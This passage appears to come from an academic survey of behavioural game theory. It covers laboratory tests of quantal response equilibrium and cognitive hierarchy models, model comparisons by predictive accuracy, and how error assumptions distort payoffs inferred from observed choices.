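Goldfarb and Xiao then estimated a cognitive hierarchy in which a manager's background affects how many steps the manager thinks ahead. Type-0 managers ignore the competition. The model is attractive partly because it makes a single prediction. Entry games usually have several Nash equilibria, because if a city can support only one firm, either of two firms could enter. Researchers who assume equilibrium often have to give up predicting which firm will enter, and then they can't use information about individual managers.

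Two results support the estimates. Firms whose managers had higher estimated ability in 1998 were more likely to survive and, if they survived, had higher revenue. Estimated ability was also much higher in 2002, after a wave of failures. Only 42% of the firms licensed to enter these markets in 1998 were still independent in 2002, so one would expect the remaining managers to be better at anticipating competition, either because the others had left or because those who stayed had learned.

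Neither result shows that thinking ahead distinguishes these managers. Someone with more experience and a better education may also be better at raising money or controlling costs, and either skill would help a firm survive. Goldfarb and Xiao acknowledge other explanations for the link between backgrounds and entry but argue that differences in strategic ability fit the data best. Their estimates rest on the assumption that a manager's background matters because it affects the ability to predict competitors, not because it brings some other advantage in uncrowded markets.

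Electricity auctions allow a more direct test because economists can estimate what it costs each plant to produce power. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller found in 2008 that some firms bid much closer to the equilibrium prediction than others. In 2019, Hortaçsu, Puller and two co-authors fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to bids in the Texas market. Because they had data on the firms' marginal costs, they could calculate the most profitable bid for any belief about the other bidders. A bid that would be best only if rivals behaved naively was therefore evidence of shallow reasoning, whereas in the telephone data the same kind of mistake could have been a sign of low costs. They found that larger firms bid as if they were more sophisticated.

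## Experimental tests of the noise models and the cost of choosing the wrong one

Researchers can test the assumed error models in the laboratory because they set the payoffs. They have found that people tend to choose better actions more often, but not in the exact proportions the logit formula predicts.

### Following the wrong payoff

Melo and colleagues had 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, play variants of a card game. Two players, Row and Column, each name 1, 2 or Joker. In the basic game, Row gets 30 when one player names 1 and the other names 2, or when both name Joker, and 10 otherwise. Column gets 30 when Row gets 10, and vice versa. Three other versions change some of Row's payoffs but none of Column's. In one, the bonus game, Row gets 20 instead of 10 when both players name 1.

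If errors have a fixed distribution, choices satisfy an inequality called cyclic monotonicity, which means they should shift towards the actions whose expected payoffs have risen most. The table shows Row players' choices, along with expected payoffs calculated from how often Column players named each card.

| Row's action | Expected payoff, basic game | Expected payoff, bonus game | Share, basic game | Share, bonus game |
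|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

To check the condition, we multiply each action's change in payoff by its change in share and add up:

1.65 × 0.200 + 3.24 × (−0.129) + (−0.02) × (−0.071) ≈ −0.09.

Cyclic monotonicity requires a total of zero or more. In the bonus game, Row players more often named 1, the action whose payoff the experimenters had visibly raised. But Column players also named 1 more often (49% of the time, up from 33%), which roughly doubled what Row players gained by naming 2. The pooled frequencies violate cyclic monotonicity in all three pairs of games that include the bonus game and satisfy it in the other three.

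Four games also form cycles of three and four, which gives 40 inequalities across the two roles. Melo and colleagues scaled each violation by its sampling error and added up the squares. The total was 68.2, far above the 30.0 needed to reject QRE at the 5% level. All of it came from Row players, since the pooled choices of Column players satisfied every inequality.

For individual subjects, the same test rejected QRE in only 29 of 96 cases at the 5% level and in 41 at the 20% level. Melo and colleagues conclude that people differ a good deal. However, differences in how noisy people are can't alone explain the pooled result. The inequalities are linear in the choice probabilities, so if each player satisfies them when facing the same expected payoffs, their average choice probabilities do too. Differences in beliefs could explain the result, as could differences between groups, since only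 one of the three sessions played the bonus game.

The individual tests also had little data. Each subject played each game 10 or 20 times, whereas the simulations that checked the test's power used at least 250 rounds per game. On average, a subject's choices violated 42% of the inequalities, though often by too little to rule out chance. The individual results are therefore consistent with quantal response but don't give it much support.

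### Matching pennies with unknown errors

Melo and colleagues had to assume how much subjects valued money, although their results hardly changed when they allowed for different degrees of risk aversion. Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated this along with the distribution of errors. In December 2022, 100 students at the University of Vienna each played 200 rounds of matching pennies, half of them in each role. Losing always paid 8, and each player had one way of winning that paid 16. The prize for the other way of winning varied from 10 to 48 in steps of two, separately for each player, so there were 400 versions of the game. Opponents changed at random, and each student received the earnings from one randomly selected round.

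Under the assumptions that errors were logit and players valued money linearly, the test rejected quantal response for 70% of participants at the 5% level. Dropping either assumption reduced this to about 50%, and dropping both reduced it to 30%. When all participants were pooled, the test rejected QRE under every set of assumptions, but with 10,000 choices in each role, even a small departure from the model is detectable. The most flexible version of QRE still achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing.

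The estimated errors did not have the logit's shape. Very small and very large errors were more common than in a logistic distribution with the same variance, and moderate errors were rarer. The errors also didn't average zero. Participants appeared to overvalue one of the two actions by about €3, or 6% of the largest prize, and Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute this to a habit of choosing the action at the top of the screen. (By their own formula, a positive average error favours the action in the second row of their payoff table, so this explanation requires that action to have been on top.)

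On a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, the bias is 0.08. Participants would choose the favoured action more than half the time even if its payoff was up to 0.08 lower. In the running example, A is better than B by 0.1, so a bias of this size could cancel most of the gap or nearly double it.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also simulated players who were in an exact QRE but were risk averse and had non-logistic errors. They ran a test that should reject a true model only 5% of the time. The table shows how often it rejected QRE in samples of 2,000 rounds.

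| What the analyst assumed | Symmetric errors | Asymmetric errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific about money or errors | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Linear value of money, correct errors | 100% | 94.4% |
| Correct value of money, logit errors | 33.2% | 100% |

In three of the four cases with a wrong assumption, the test rejected a true hypothesis more than 90% of the time. An analyst who relied on it would have concluded that the players were not responding to payoffs as QRE requires, when in fact the assumed utility function or error distribution was wrong.

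With 200 rounds, as in the tests of individual participants, even the flexible test rejected true QRE in 9% or 16% of samples, depending on the errors. It may therefore have wrongly rejected QRE for some of the 30% of participants who failed. When both simulated players were level 1, the test rejected QRE in only 49% or 26% of samples, although it nearly always did so when one player thought one step less than the opponent. The failure rate fell from 70% to 30% probably both because the flexible test makes fewer false rejections and because the flexible model can fit more behaviour that isn't quantal response.

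### Estimates of λ and populations that mix them

With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the logit model gives a λ of 7.5 in the Vienna data. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.7 from an earlier matching-pennies experiment, and Wu and colleagues use 7.6. The similarity of these values is not evidence for the logit formula, because the Vienna data reject logit errors.

Estimates can also differ a lot between games. In *S Equilibrium*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) fitted a separate λ to each of 13 three-action games played by 141 subjects. Their payoffs are in tokens, so to compare the estimates we need to rescale each game's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. In one game, λ was 0.063 per token and payoffs ranged over 230 tokens, so the rescaled λ is about 14.5. In another, λ was 0.033 and the range was 90 tokens, so the rescaled λ is about 3. The logit model fitted the second game very badly,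 so its λ is a poor measure of how careful those players were.

A wrong λ rescales every inferred gap, so it matters most to an observer who has to set an amount. Suppose an observer assumes a λ of 7.6 and wants to pay the player just enough to make B as attractive as A. Estimates of λ from human experiments range from 4 to 16. If the true value is 4, the offer will be about half the right amount, and if it is 16, the offer will be about twice the right amount.

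A different problem arises when logit players have different λs. In 2011, the economist Russell Golman showed that such a group does not, as a whole, behave like a logit player. Suppose half of the group has a λ of 4 and the other half has a λ of 16. The table below shows how often the group chooses the better of two actions, and what an analyst would infer by treating the group as a single logit player and estimating λ from the smallest payoff gap.

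| True gap | Share choosing the better action | Single λ that fits this share | Gap inferred with λ = 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 9.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 4.9 | 0.42 |

As the gap grows, the careful players hardly ever make a mistake, so almost all the remaining mistakes come from the careless ones and the group looks less precise. The analyst therefore underestimates large gaps, and more data of the same kind would not help.

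When there are only two actions, an error distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the logistic can describe the mixed group exactly. The Vienna estimates have this shape, which is one reason to suspect that those participants differed in how careful they were. Golman proved that with four or more actions, no model with independent and identically distributed errors can reproduce the group's behaviour. An observer who can tell individuals apart can avoid the problem by estimating a separate λ for each, if each makes enough choices.

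### Which models predict best

Researchers have also compared the models by how well they predict choices in new games. Wright and Leyton-Brown repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of their games and measured how much probability it assigned to people's choices in the rest. Nash equilibrium with trembles did worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the individual data sets. Neither noise nor limited depth clearly explained people's departures from equilibrium better. QRE and a related noise-based model predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on five data sets, and worse on five others, including the pooled data.

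Quantal level-k assumes that people make mistakes more often when those mistakes reduce their payoff less, and that they think only a few steps ahead. It generally predicted better than models with only one of these assumptions, which suggests that both are true of people and that neither assumption can replace the other. The quantal cognitive hierarchy model predicted better than quantal level-k and used fewer parameters.

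The absolute improvements were less impressive. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy made a typical observed choice about 16% more likely than uniform guessing did. Over the roughly 1,400 choices in a test set, this compounded to make the pooled data about 10⁹⁰ times as likely.

Later studies used many more games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A deep neural network trained on these data predicted choices better than the leading behavioural theories. Part of what those theories treat as random error must therefore follow a pattern, and an observer who attributed it to the players' payoffs would infer those payoffs incorrectly.

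A neural network can also replace the random level-0 player in a cognitive hierarchy. *ElementaryNet* (2025) restricts such a network so that it cannot reason strategically. The network predicted poorly alone, but as the level-0 part of a model with higher levels it did about as well as GameNet, an earlier network without the restriction. The restriction matters because if the level-0 network could reason about opponents, the estimated shares of the higher levels would no longer measure how deeply people think. The comparison with GameNet is somewhat rough, because the results depended heavily on which games were in the training and test sets.

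Language models offer another way to apply a theory to new games. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, gave GPT-4o several sets of instructions describing different depths of reasoning. They chose the mixture of instructions that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices in a game where players request an amount between 11 and 20 and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. They then generated 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one game each.

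In an average game, the language model's simulated players gave people's choices 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy did, and 1.38 times as much as a symmetric Nash equilibrium. By this measure, equilibrium predicted choices better than the cognitive hierarchy, the reverse of what one would expect from Wright and Leyton-Brown's results. This may be because many of the new games had a dominant strategy. Neither benchmark was a quantal hierarchy, the kind of model that had done best in the earlier comparison.

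Manning and Horton also tried instructions with no basis in theory, such as imitating historical figures or personality types. Some of these matched human choices in one version of the request game but failed in others. A close match to the data from a single game is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured how people choose.

### Accurate predictions with the wrong parameters

In most of these comparisons, the researchers used each model to predict choices from the true payoffs. An observer who wants to learn payoffs has to infer them from choices, and a model can predict choices well for reasons that make it fail at this inference. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that quantal level-k predicted best with values that didn't fit the parameters' economic meaning, which was one of their reasons for looking for a simpler model.

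One of the games in Goeree and García-Pola shows how this can happen. Two players each choose R, B or Y, with these payoffs in tokens:

| | Opponent plays R | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses R | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| Player chooses B | 10 | 100 | 240 |
| Player chooses Y | 10 | 110 | 120 |

Subjects chose R 7% of the time, B 71% and Y 22%. A logit QRE with a λ of 0.063 reproduces these frequencies almost perfectly, but it assumes that subjects knew them. When asked, subjects expected R 13% of the time, B 53% and Y 34%. Under those beliefs, B's expected payoff exceeded Y's by 35 tokens and R's by 68, compared with 19 and 36 under the actual frequencies. A logit response to the average stated beliefs fits the choices just as well, with a λ of about 0.034.

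We can't determine which λ is right from the choices alone. An analyst who applied 0.063 from this game to one in which people's beliefs were accurate would expect them to be almost twice as sensitive to payoffs as the stated beliefs suggest. If the payoffs in the new game were unknown, the analyst would infer payoff differences only about half as large as the true ones.

In all 13 games, average beliefs differed significantly from average choices. Subjects still chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs 64% of the time, the second-best reply 26% of the time and the worst 11%. The experiment therefore supports the idea that players make mistakes less often when those mistakes lower their payoffs more, but it does not support QRE's assumption that beliefs are correct.

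### Models that assume less

Some games leave QRE with no way to fit the data, even if the analyst gives up the logit formula. In another of Goeree and García-Pola's games, 88% of subjects chose B:

| | Opponent plays R | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Player chooses B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Player chooses Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

B cannot be the most common choice in a regular QRE, where actions that pay more are more common. If B were the most common, Y would pay more on average than R, so Y would be more common than R. But then Y would also pay more than B, so B could not be the most common. This contradiction disappears if subjects respond to their stated beliefs, because B is the best reply to those beliefs, though only by 0.4 tokens.

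M equilibrium, the model of Goeree and Louis, uses only the order of the payoffs. Players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, given their beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong, as long as they rank the actions in the same order as the opponents' actual choices would. The model predicts a set of possible behaviours instead of a single point and has no parameters to estimate. Goeree and Louis tested it with five versions of matching pennies for which Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k all predict the same behaviour. People's choices and beliefs differed significantly between the versions, in ways that M equilibrium allows.

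M equilibrium can allow too wide a range of behaviour. If one action pays $10 and the other pays nothing, it allows any behaviour in which people choose the $10 more than half the time. It can also rule out behaviour that occurs. In one three-action game, it predicts that people will choose all three actions equally often, but subjects chose them 14%, 38% and 48% of the time.

S equilibrium, which Goeree and García-Pola propose as a remedy, assumes only that people choose the best action most often and that the action that is best given their beliefs is also best given actual play. A parameter ε limits mistakes by requiring each inferior action to occur less than ε times as often as the most common one. With ε set at one sixth, the model's predictions covered 5% of all possible behaviour and included 58% of the observed choices. Regular QRE's predictions included 59% of the choices but covered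 21% of all possible behaviour. When Goeree and García-Pola estimated a separate parameter for each game, their tests rejected logit QRE in nine of the 13 games, level-k in seven and S equilibrium in none. That comparison favours S equilibrium because it predicts a set, and data can fall within a set more easily than they can match a point. S equilibrium also predicted best in games left out of the estimation.

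Rank-dependent choice equilibrium, which Goeree and other co-authors introduced in 2019, stays closer to QRE by keeping the assumption of correct beliefs, but it replaces the logit formula with restrictions based on the order of expected payoffs. Hoelzemann and colleagues point out that its testable predictions still require the analyst to know how players value the outcomes, and that nobody had yet derived a formal statistical test of it.

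These models are safer for learning payoffs, but an observer can infer less with them. The table shows what an observer who didn't know the payoffs could infer under each model if subjects chose B 71% of the time, Y 22% and R 7%.

| Model | What the choices reveal about average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Logit with λ = 0.063 | B is better than Y by 19 tokens and better than R by 37 |
| M equilibrium | B is better than Y, and Y is better than R |
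| S equilibrium | B is better than both |

The last row may be enough for an observer who only has to decide which action to discourage. Setting a payment or a fine requires numerical estimates, which must come from a stronger model or a better experiment.

### How much error payoff inference can tolerate

Wu and colleagues report that simulations on randomly generated games suggest their learning method is robust to departures from strict logit choice. But their theorems cover only logit followers, and the artificial departures may not resemble those of real people. How much a departure matters also depends on the size of the payoff gap.

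Suppose a player has a λ of 8 but in 2% of rounds stops paying attention and picks one of two actions at random. An observer who knows λ but is unaware of the lapses will infer the gaps in the table, even with unlimited data.

| True gap | Share of the better action without lapses | Share with lapses | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.0% | 68.6% | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 97.2% | 0.45 |
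| 0.9 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0.57 |

The lapses hardly affect the smallest inferred gap, but they reduce the largest by more than a third. Because the player takes the worse action at least 1% of the time, the inferred gap can never exceed 0.574, however large the true gap is. The wrong model can match each of these shares exactly, so it would do very well in a test of prediction. But the payoffs inferred with it would still be wrong, and so would its predictions for a game in which the same gaps were halved.

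Hoelzemann and colleagues' flexible method avoids this because it does not assume a shape for the errors. In their simulations with 2,000 rounds, its estimates of both the error distribution and the value of money were close to the truth.

Paying a bonus for the worse action also works when the observer doesn't know the shape of the errors. If the errors favour neither action, the bonus at which the player chooses both equally often equals the payoff gap. This holds whether the player follows the logit formula, has occasional lapses or belongs to a population with different λs. A position bias like the one in Vienna would shift the result by 0.08, so the observer should repeat the measurement with the actions swapped on the screen and average the results.
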